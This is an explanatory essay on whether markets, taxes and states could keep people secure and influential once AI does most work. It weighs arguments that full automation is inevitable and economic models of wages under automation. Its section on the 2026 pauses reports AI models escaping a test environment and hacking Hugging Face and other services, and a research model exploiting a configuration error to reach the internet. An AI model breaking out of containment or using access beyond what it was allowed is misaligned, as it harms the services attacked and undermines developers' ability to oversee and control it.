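# Whether economic and political systems can support people once AI does most of the work

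## The question and the ideas it rests on

Most adults in modern economies live on what they or someone in their household earns from work. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots come to do most of that work more cheaply, people will lose their main income, and governments and companies will lose one of their reasons to consider what ordinary people want. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether markets, property, taxes and states would still keep people fed, comfortable and able to influence events. Some also think the change is unavoidable, and some think it will be more peaceful if displaced workers, owners, states and perhaps even AI systems all end up with something to protect.

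Since the industrial revolution, the number of machines has grown much faster than the number of workers. Workers were scarce relative to machines, and their wages rose along with output. Mass-produced machines that could do the workers' own jobs would end that scarcity.

### How people make a living

People get money in three main ways. They sell their labour. They own shares, houses or land and collect dividends, interest or rent. Or they receive transfers, which are payments a government makes without buying anything, such as pensions and unemployment benefit. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners.

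*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how people might lose influence bit by bit, without machines suddenly seizing power. For the United States, it puts the labour share at about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), which it describes as stable for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70%. These figures matter to the paper because they describe a loop in which people earn money by making things for other people, then spend it on what other people make. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages, and can pay for it because the customer has a job too.

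The spending figure is fairly accurate. American consumers spent at an annual rate of $20.79 trillion in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)* (2026). That was 68% of GDP, which the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* (2025) put at $30.49 trillion. The bureau puts spending at $21.53 trillion for the first quarter of 2026, which is roughly 67.5% of GDP if GDP is extrapolated using the growth rates in *Gross Domestic Product (A191RP1Q027SBEA)* (2026). The share has not always been near 68%. The bureau's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) shows 81.8% for 1932, in the depths of the Depression, and 62.7% for 1941.

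The idea of a constant labour share needs more correction. The share stood at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, and leaves out government, non-profit institutions, households and farms, so its 53% cannot be compared directly with the 60% for the whole economy. The decline within the series is still hard to reconcile with a constant share. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, gives 65% for the early 1950s on the same measure, so the share has fallen about twelve points in seventy years. The decline began long before modern AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes it to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad, with automation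 a more recent influence and AI only a possible one. A falling share does not have to mean falling pay. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Most people own too little for income from capital to replace their wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The paper's explanation for why wealth is more unequal than income is that each person has only one brain and can't accumulate more or leave it to their children, whereas capital can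 grow without limit and be inherited. Government transfers depend on tax revenue, and most governments now raise much of that from people who work.

### Where political weight comes from

People use their influence deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott companies, or turn down jobs in industries they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have a less visible but more important influence, because states and companies have needed them in order to function. Governments have needed people to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed states towards wider political rights and public schooling, since a state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has to offer them something. Dictatorships depend on people less, but they still need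 police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

These sources of influence would not all weaken in the same way. Strikes lose their force once employers can switch the work to machines. Paying tax gives citizens little leverage over a government funded by the profits of AI companies, and military service gives them little leverage over a government whose weapons need no crews. The right to vote, however, does not legally depend on anyone's usefulness. Much of the disagreement over the political future is about whether elections can still give citizens influence when the other sources have gone. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it, but they argue from other scholars' historical work and do not test the claim themselves.

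### Full automation and what falls short of it

Full automation is a state in which machines can do every paid task at least as well and as cheaply as people. The cost condition matters because a hospital has no reason to install a robot nurse that costs three times a nurse's salary. Some people might still work under full automation because they enjoy it, because some customers prefer a human being, or because they will accept very low pay.

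Growiec and colleagues use a close relative of this definition. For them, transformative AI is a set of algorithms that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, so that full automation follows once firms put it to use. They separate it from AI that assists workers with an equation. Let H be human cognitive work, AI the cognitive work of machines, and S the total amount of thinking the economy has to draw on:

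S = (β·H^ω + (1 − β)·AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, and ω measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When ω is below zero, AI is a tool. S is zero without human work, and the quantity of human work limits how large S can get, however much AI is added. When ω is between 0 and 1, machines can do the work alone, since S stays positive even when H is zero. Growiec and colleagues also consider a transition in which machines can do some essential tasks but others still need a person, so people remain a bottleneck however few those tasks are.

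Kulveit and colleagues make the same contrast using the calculator. Calculators replaced manual arithmetic, but people still had to know what to calculate and why. An AI system that can also decide what to calculate can do the part of the job that kept those people employed.

AI systems in late 2026 can carry out long pieces of computer work on their own, but nobody has shown that they can do every job, so full automation remains a forecast. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Growiec and colleagues cite an older METR estimate that this length doubles every seven months. They describe these tasks as ones that AI can "reliably perform", which is too strong for a measure of success half the time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024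 at 89 days, although a correction in March cut recent models' values by up to 20%. By May, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest its current tasks can reliably measure. Growiec and colleagues call AI's economic effects disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, which they attribute to slow adoption and the need for firms to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. They add that a shortage of robots may protect manual workers for longer than office workers.

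### Viability and disempowerment

Viability is people's ability to live on secure terms once machines do the work, and it has three levels. The lowest is subsistence, meaning food, shelter, heat and basic medical care. The next is prosperity, a standard of living that people today would recognise as good. The highest is influence over collective decisions, including the power to remove a government and to affect what the economy produces. A society could reach one level without reaching the next. Security matters at every level. For example, a family that can eat only because an official has decided to send it money this year is not secure.

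Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, but their share of resources and decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, although the economy around them is wealthy.

The relative kind could look like success. Suppose people begin with 100% of all income, and their share then falls to 1% while the economy grows a thousandfold. Their total income is now ten times what it was (0.01 × 1,000 = 10), but someone or something else decides how to spend the other 99%. Depending on who counts as "people", that may be a small class of owners, a state, or companies that AI systems run for themselves.

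The tenfold gain could come only after a period of lower income, and most people might not share in it. If people's share fell to 1% within twenty years while the economy grew by 20% a year, the economy would be about 38 times larger, but people would have only 38% of their original income. They would have to survive on less until growth made up the loss. Even after the tenfold gain, if the richest 1% of people held 95% of the human share, the other 99% would split half of what everyone together used to earn.

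Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing expensive while entertainment costs almost nothing. Suppliers might also stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive if human customers account for a tiny part of demand. Either change would turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. They present these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are.

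Kulveit and colleagues argue that even with a tenfold income, humanity would lose the ability to direct the world's resources towards ends of its own choosing. This will mainly persuade readers who already care about that ability. Others might reasonably think the income a good bargain and a share of the total only a matter of pride. A more practical argument is that influence makes income more secure, so it is worth having even for someone who cares only about food and comfort. People with 1% of the resources and little political weight would keep their tenfold income only as long as whoever holds the other 99% allows it, or as long as laws they can no longer enforce stay in place.

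### The argument as a whole

These ideas combine into an argument with four links:

1. Full automation will come.
2. Wages then stop supporting most people.
3. Institutions that no longer need people's work, taxes or service lose their reasons to serve them.
4. An inclusive transition, meaning one that leaves every party able to gain or lose from the change with a stake in keeping the peace, could prevent this.

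Each link needs its own kind of evidence. The evidence on whether full automation will come includes measurements of AI capability and arguments about whether a firm or country could hold back while its rivals went ahead. The claim about wages relies on economic models, because no economy has ever been fully automated and present-day statistics can only show the effects of partial automation. The claim about institutions draws on political models and the record of rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than taxes on their people's work. That comparison is imperfect, since even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials. Evidence on an inclusive transition is the most scattered. It includes game-theoretic models of when parties prefer a bargain to a fight, historical cases in which governments did or did not compensate people who lost out from a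 major change, and experiments that give people an income without work.

The later links can hold even if the first one fails. Kulveit and colleagues use simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh to sketch a path where wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. Wages could also disappear without hardship if people owned enough capital, or if governments taxed capital and paid out the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues favour such policies and think they are the most likely to produce a lasting fall in inequality, assuming AI serves human ends. But their analysis covers income and wealth, not political influence. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state that pays everyone's living costs gains leverage over everyone, and they write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

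## The argument that full automation cannot be avoided

The boldest defence of the first link, that full automation will come, is a short essay from Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor. On this view, a country or company that refuses to replace workers with machines only leaves others to do it. The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to speed up automation, so Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion, although that doesn't make it wrong.

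Their case rests on four premises:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, in an order that nobody chose. Telescopes had to wait for ground lenses, and electric lighting had to wait for electricity.
2. History shows how little freedom people have within that order. Separate inventors make the same discovery at about the same time, and isolated societies arrive at the same basic technologies.
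3. People can hold a technology back only when something else does its job about as well and nearly as cheaply. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, restraint fails.
4. Machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that help workers, because a tool is no use without a worker to hold it.

They conclude that AI will eventually do virtually every job, and that people can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. The wording is more cautious than the title, since they expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" and accept that bans and regulation can cause delays.

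### Inventors and societies working apart

Hardly anyone disputes that inventions build on one another. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago agrees that nobody could have invented the internet before the industrial revolution. But he argues that people can still choose what to develop next. Nobody has to build bigger arrows before bigger shields, and engineers could develop ways to defend computer networks before they develop new ways to attack them.

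The second premise has to rule out that choice, and its best examples are inventions that different people arrived at around the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention in progress, for an almost identical design. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

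These cases show that no single inventor was indispensable. If Bell had taken up another trade, people would have had telephones at about the same time. But the cases don't show that a society could not have refused the telephone, because no society tried. Hall and Héroult worked from the same chemistry, for the same eager buyers, and no government tried to stop either of them. Two people in the same conditions could be expected to find the same answer, and that tells us little about what happens when governments change the conditions. The list is also necessarily incomplete, because it can't include inventions that nobody made.

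Societies that developed apart should be a better test, because they did not share a scientific literature. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been separate from those of Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs nevertheless had irrigated farming, street grids, money, monumental stone buildings, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. They add that civilisations far apart in space and time independently developed metallurgy, writing and the wheel.

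The wheel is a poor example of an unavoidable technology. As Drago observes, the peoples of Mesoamerica knew about wheels and put them on toys, but they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and carried their goods along them on foot. The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animals fit to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. His own explanation, that these societies had other priorities, is also a guess. Whatever the reason, societies that understood this basic and useful invention left it largely unused for centuries.

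The comparison is also evidence against any fixed timetable. The Spanish arrived with ocean-going ships, steel and gunpowder, none of which the Aztecs had. Two societies can move in the same general direction and still be thousands of years apart. Drago adds that Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. After the fall of Rome, builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

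Barnett and colleagues could answer that the wheel did eventually reach Mexico and that people did eventually build complicated clocks. Drago complains that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders can always ask for more time. He has a point, but his examples are also inconclusive, because nearly all of them are delays. They show that useful technologies can arrive very late, but give little reason to think that people can do without one forever.

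The essay also applies this reasoning to AI. It estimates that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known early model, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. Drago replies that the gap was short because of decisions people made. Google published the design these models are based on when it could have kept it secret, donors gave money to OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Different decisions would probably have delayed these models by years. A delay of centuries is harder to believe, with so many companies buying the same chips.

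### When people have held a technology back

The third premise is the most important for policy. An obvious counterexample is that several countries have restricted or given up nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues reply that this was easy because a country without nuclear reactors can burn coal or gas or build dams. They think nuclear weapons are the better comparison, because nothing else can replace them and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

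Nuclear weapons are a more mixed case than this suggests. Nine states have them, and none has used one in war since 1945. Countries such as Germany and Japan have the money and the engineers to build them but have chosen not to, partly because they rely on American protection. That protection is a kind of substitute, which fits the premise. But the essay treats invention, spread and use as one thing. Restraint failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but it limited their spread and has so far prevented their use in every war since then. Full automation depends on use as well as invention, because machines replace workers only once employers use them.

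The essay's other examples are failed attempts to contain a technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not stop Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. In each case, one government or a few tried to contain something that other people already had or could easily copy. It is less clear what would happen if everyone able to build a technology agreed to hold back before any of them had it. China did keep the secret of raising silkworms from spreading west for centuries after its silk began to sell there, but it was protecting a monopoly, and the secret eventually got out.

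Human cloning is the closest example of lasting restraint on a technology. Barnett and colleagues call it a genuine exception, but argue that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Their explanation is reasonable, but people have still delayed a feasible technology for about a generation. If people could delay full automation for that long, a worker who is forty today could expect to retire first.

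Drago thinks the premise can't be refuted, because whether a technology's advantage counts as decisive depends on whether people went on to develop it. This objection would be fair if the outcome were the only way to judge the advantage, but for cloning the essay gives a separate test, which is how soon the technology pays off. AI that can do a job pays off as soon as a company installs it, so by this test it belongs with the technologies that people have found hard to resist. The premise holds up as a rough generalisation, but the cases behind it are too few and too varied to make it a law.

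Drago's more useful objection is that people can create substitutes. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price. Governments and investors put money into solar and wind power for years before either was economic, and both became competitive. He wants them to do the same for AI that keeps people in work. The comparison is imperfect, because a kilowatt-hour from a solar panel does the same job as one from a coal plant. An employer who automates a job usually wants to stop paying the wage, and would still have to pay it with a tool that keeps the worker.

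### Tools against replacements

Barnett and colleagues defend the fourth premise with the example of cleaning a room. We could give a human cleaner a better tool, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, or we could build a robot that cleans the whole room by itself. Every room still needs a person if we only improve the tools, but a factory can produce a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

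The example assumes robots that are as good and as cheap as a human cleaner, so it shows only which method wins once full automation is possible. It can't show that full automation will become possible, or when.

Drago argues that tools for helping people do their jobs could stay competitive with full automation for a long time. Such tools would have more buyers than there are companies looking to automate, so their makers would get more feedback and could improve them faster. People whose jobs are at risk would pay for anything that helped them keep up. He suggests AI models that belong to one person and learn from that person's knowledge, smaller models that people run on their own equipment, and powerful systems limited to one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing such personal models, so he too has a commercial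 interest in the question.

Part of this argument is weaker now, because Drago relied on the clumsiness of the AI agents of 2025 and today's agents are far more capable. He also points out a weakness in his own plan, which is that the market for tools would shrink as ordinary people lost their jobs and had less money to spend. Tools would therefore need an early lead, and he does not promise that they would keep it.

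### The long run and the pressure of competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the idea behind the essay more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Neglecting a line of research would not keep its results out of reach forever, because progress elsewhere would eventually make them obtainable with a tiny effort.

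Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. Even if the conjecture is true, he notes, the direction of research funding can affect when a capability arrives, and having a capability does not mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. He compares technological development to a journey in which people may know where a traveller will be after five hours without knowing where she will be after one.

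If the conjecture is true, it supports the technical half of full automation, that machines will one day be able to do the work. It doesn't imply that they will do every job as cheaply as people, and it is consistent with a wait of ten years or ten thousand.

Competition is the usual reason for expecting the wait to be short. Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives to adopt AI:

- Companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that let AI systems make faster and better decisions.
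- A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train and can't be copied.
- Employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, and AI systems face few equivalent costs.
- People and companies invest less in skills that they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes automation more attractive.

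Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers choose those that perform best. The systems that spread will therefore be those that win business, even if nobody planned this.

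These arguments explain why one company would struggle to resist automation on its own, but they apply less to governments. Parliaments wrote the tax and employment laws that make people expensive to employ, and they could change those laws or tax machines as well. Students would have a reason to keep training for a profession if they expected the law to protect it. Airlines compete fiercely, but none gains by skipping safety inspections, because regulators would ground its planes. However, AI systems would be easier to copy than people under any law, and rival countries have no common regulator. The pressure to automate is hardest to escape when it comes from competition between countries. Barnett and colleagues also point to this competition, writing that a nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind.

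Their essay also treats people's ability to act together as fixed, but it has changed before. States today inspect one another's weapons and share warnings about epidemics, which they couldn't do two centuries ago, and AI itself might help them foresee dangers or check that others are keeping an agreement. A civilisation that coordinated better could choose among technologies in ways past ones could not, so restraint may achieve more than it has in the past. But better coordination might come too late, and companies that profit from automation have good reason to oppose it.

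Another objection is that people who are certain AI will transform society, as opposed to those who think it probably will, depend on a reading of history that no experiment could settle. Fisher and Severini (2025) reached this conclusion in *Making AI Inevitable*, a review of the debate. Such readings have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have made similar mistakes. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to the spread of the internet and expected it to stop at about 72% of people, but about 92% of Americans now use it.

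Fisher and Severini also warn that the belief can be self-fulfilling. Companies and states that think human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first. If it does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. There is some sign of this at OpenAI. When the company tightened its safety rules in August 2026, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such beliefs can change, but they aren't necessarily wrong, and a company has good reason to fear losing to a rival that really is close behind.

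### What "inevitable" might mean

The word "inevitable" covers four different claims: that full automation is possible, that it will come eventually, that its date is fixed, and that its form and the distribution of its benefits are fixed. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Historical examples such as the telephone don't show whether a machine can do a nurse's job. Barnett and colleagues assert that a machine could in principle perform any task. The best reasons to agree are that human brains and bodies are physical systems and that AI has taken over one kind of task after another. An employer needs only the work, so full automation doesn't depend on whether real intelligence has to be biological, as some philosophers hold. Jobs in which the customer is paying for a human being, such as a priest or a live musician, are harder cases, because a machine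 might never do them as well, however capable it became.

The claim that full automation will come eventually has reasonable support from Bostrom's conjecture, the incentives to adopt AI, and the long record of useful technologies appearing sooner or later. But it holds only if research continues, costs fall far enough, and countries don't establish a lasting worldwide agreement to stop. We can't judge from history how such an agreement would fare, because no one has tried one with a technology this profitable.

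The evidence is against a fixed date for full automation. Carts, geared machines and solar power all came earlier or later because of what people did. Mechanize's own recruitment advertisement refers to accelerating automation, which would be impossible if the date were fixed.

The essay says little about what form automation will take or how its gains will be distributed, beyond remarking that humanity will develop technologies "in roughly the same way". France and Germany have had the same nuclear physics and similar engineers for decades, yet France still gets most of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Bostrom likewise expects the results of a new capability to depend on laws, institutions, the order of inventions and chance. Barnett and colleagues think full automation will be good for people, bringing great abundance and longer lives, but that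 prediction needs an argument about who will own the machines and what will happen to wages. Drago notes that Barnett had earlier warned that wages could fall below what people need to survive.

### The pauses of 2026

Several times in the second half of 2026, the leading AI companies slowed down even though their rivals were close behind. Someone who read the essay strictly would not have expected this.

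In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately restricted the use of its most advanced models inside its research clusters, and later reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its tighter security. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that by late August OpenAI had resumed some smaller training runs but was still holding back the largest one it had planned.

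On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI had to pause work again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company halted training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found several, including routes to the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's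 systems earlier in the year. They had not verified the company's fixes for those weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The latest pause is the longest, and no accident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company is moving engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, is continuing smaller research projects, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

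Amodei also wants Congress to pass a law, because he doesn't think voluntary measures will bind everyone. According to the Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, he proposes an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. OpenAI's leaders replied by proposing a movable limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but did not explain governments' role. President Donald Trump had been sceptical of the September appeals. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did. Competition law is another obstacle, because a joint slowdown among rivals could count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether such a slowdown would be legal.

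The pauses weaken the claim that competition leaves a company no choice. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although a favourable broker's report and the company's entry into a stock index that day make it hard to tell how investors viewed the news. UA.News also cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks slower progress suits the companies financially because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, a company can profit from slowing down even when competition pushes it to go faster.

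If the leading developer pauses while its nearest rival continues at full speed, the pause can delay the arrival of any given capability by at most the length of the pause or of the developer's lead, whichever is shorter. After that lead has elapsed, the rival reaches the point where the leader stopped. A company three months ahead that stops for six weeks delays the frontier by up to six weeks. If it stops for a year, it delays the frontier by three months and loses its lead. Smaller projects that continue during the pause reduce the delay further.

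For the United States as a whole, the most important rival is China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they were less able to learn from American models and copy methods that already work. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese companies too. They would still gain on the Americans, but would take more than six or seven months to catch up. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone at less risk to its lead than many people assume. This is one analyst's untested estimate.

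A pause of a few weeks can delay full automation if nothing else, such as a shortage of robots, is holding it up for longer. But we can't learn from such a pause whether full automation will eventually happen, because the effect ends once the developer resumes or a rival catches up. Testing that would require every capable developer to agree to stop, accept inspections, and keep to the agreement for years, even as the profits from breaking it grew.

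The companies have not tried to prevent full automation either. They paused to secure their systems and make their models safer, and they intend to resume development. Even OpenAI's proposed limit would be set somewhere above human intelligence, and a machine can take people's jobs without being more intelligent than they are.

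## Economic models of wages when machines can do every job

Full automation would not by itself push wages to zero. A machine that can do someone's job still takes up computing power, electricity and land that its owner could use for something else, so an employer would pay a person up to what it would cost to have the machine do the job. Economists who model full automation mostly accept this. They disagree about whether that wage would be higher than people earned before automation or too low to buy food, and their answers depend largely on which resources they assume are scarce.

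### When only computing power is scarce

Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, gives a fairly optimistic answer in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that people eventually work out how to do every kind of job with computers, and that compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, grows without limit. He includes physical jobs by counting the energy robots use as part of compute. These assumptions fall short of full automation because they don't require machines to be as cheap as people.

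Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. The amount of bottleneck work must grow for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food, delivering goods and maintaining roads. The amount of supplementary work can stay the same while the economy grows, without the work becoming extremely expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

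Bottleneck jobs attract automation because their wages would otherwise keep rising. If machines did everything except repair power lines, line repairers would become scarcer relative to everything else as the rest of the economy grew, and their pay would rise until it was cheaper to use machines. Machines therefore end up in every bottleneck job, although people may go on working beside them. Some supplementary jobs may stay entirely human, but only because so many people are available to do them that the pay is too low to make a machine worthwhile.

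In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output eventually takes this form:

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Y is the economy's output, and Q is its total compute, in operations per second. H(s) is the number of people who have skill s, such as nursing. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute a machine needs to match one of those people at the most computationally demanding task they can do. Σ is the sum over all skills. A is the extra output from one more unit of compute.

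Before machines could do every job, computers and people needed each other, and having more of one made the other more valuable. In this formula they simply add up, so a worker is worth the same as a certain number of chips. Under competition, workers earn what they add to output, which gives the wage:

W(s) = A × CEU(s)

For example, suppose that matching a nurse takes 10^16 operations a second, and that enough chips for 10^12 operations a second cost $5 a year to rent. Replacing a nurse would take 10,000 times that capacity and cost $50,000 a year, so a hospital would pay a human nurse up to $50,000. The rent would not keep falling as chips became plentiful, because in this model twice as much compute does twice as much useful work. Better software would not lower the nurse's wage either, as long as it improved every task equally, because halving the compute each task requires would halve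 CEU but double A. Nurses' wages would fall if software improved faster at nursing than at other jobs.

### A steady wage and a vanishing share

The labour share in this economy is the part of total compute that people supply:

Labour share = Σ CEU(s) × H(s) ÷ (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

The formula gives an upper bound, because the share is lower if some supplementary work stays human. Q keeps growing while the number of people barely changes, so the share falls towards zero.

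Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the low estimate, 8 billion people together supply 8 × 10^25, so their share of income is at most about 0.8% once machine compute reaches 10^28. At the high estimate, the same machine compute would leave people with up to 44%, and machines would need 10^30 to bring that limit down to 0.8%. For existing computers, he uses a 2023 estimate of 10^21. Reaching 10^28 would take a ten-million-fold increase, or about 46 years if compute doubles every two years. All these numbers are very rough, since a machine doesn't have to imitate a nurse's brain to do her job and might need far more or far fewer operations.

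A nurse in this economy could still earn $50,000 when people's share of income is below 1%. Her pay stays the same while the rest of the economy grows, which is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Her pay could also rise if machines did scientific research. Restrepo extends the model so that new technology raises the output of every worker and every unit of compute. If compute grows at a rate g, technology improves at g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Wages grow at the same rate as technology, while output grows at g + g/β. With compute growing 30% a year and β equal to 3, wages would rise 10% a year and output 40%, so the labour share would still fall towards zero.

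Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI could do every job. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce 1% of what the old economy produced. In a competitive economy, moving workers around can't raise total output, so these workers must already add at least that much to output where they are. Since wages equal what workers add to output, total wages can't have fallen. Individual workers could still earn less than before, especially if they once had a rare skill.

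The proof rules out wages lower than people could earn without any machines to help them, but not wages lower than today's. This is because the old economy in the proof has no computers or other machines that do work, and all of its income goes to wages. Today's workers use tractors, cranes and computers that somebody owns. A group that set up on its own would have to rent or buy such equipment, competing with AI companies that might pay much more for it.

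The proof also requires that compute and human skill be the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need farmland, water and energy, and if AI companies wanted those too, people there could not simply go back to living as they did before. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help people expand the supply of land and energy.

### When land is scarce as well

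Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is much less confident that supply could keep up. He later co-wrote the Mechanize essay on why automation is unavoidable. His argument starts from a standard production formula, to which he adds land as a fixed factor, an input whose supply cannot grow with the economy:

Y = T × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is again output, T is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, including machines that do people's jobs, K is other capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, and each is the share of income that goes to its input.

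If workers, capital and land all double, output doubles and wages stay the same, but land can't be doubled. If workers and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by n^(−c), where c is land's share of output. With a land share of 10%, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital would cut wages in half, and a millionfold increase would cut them to a quarter of their original level.

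Better technology could offset this slow decline. If workers and capital grew by 30% a year, technology would have to improve by about 2.7% a year to keep wages steady. But the formula assumes that land's share of income never changes. If it were hard to run machines and grow crops with less land, landowners' share would rise as land became scarcer, and wages would fall faster.

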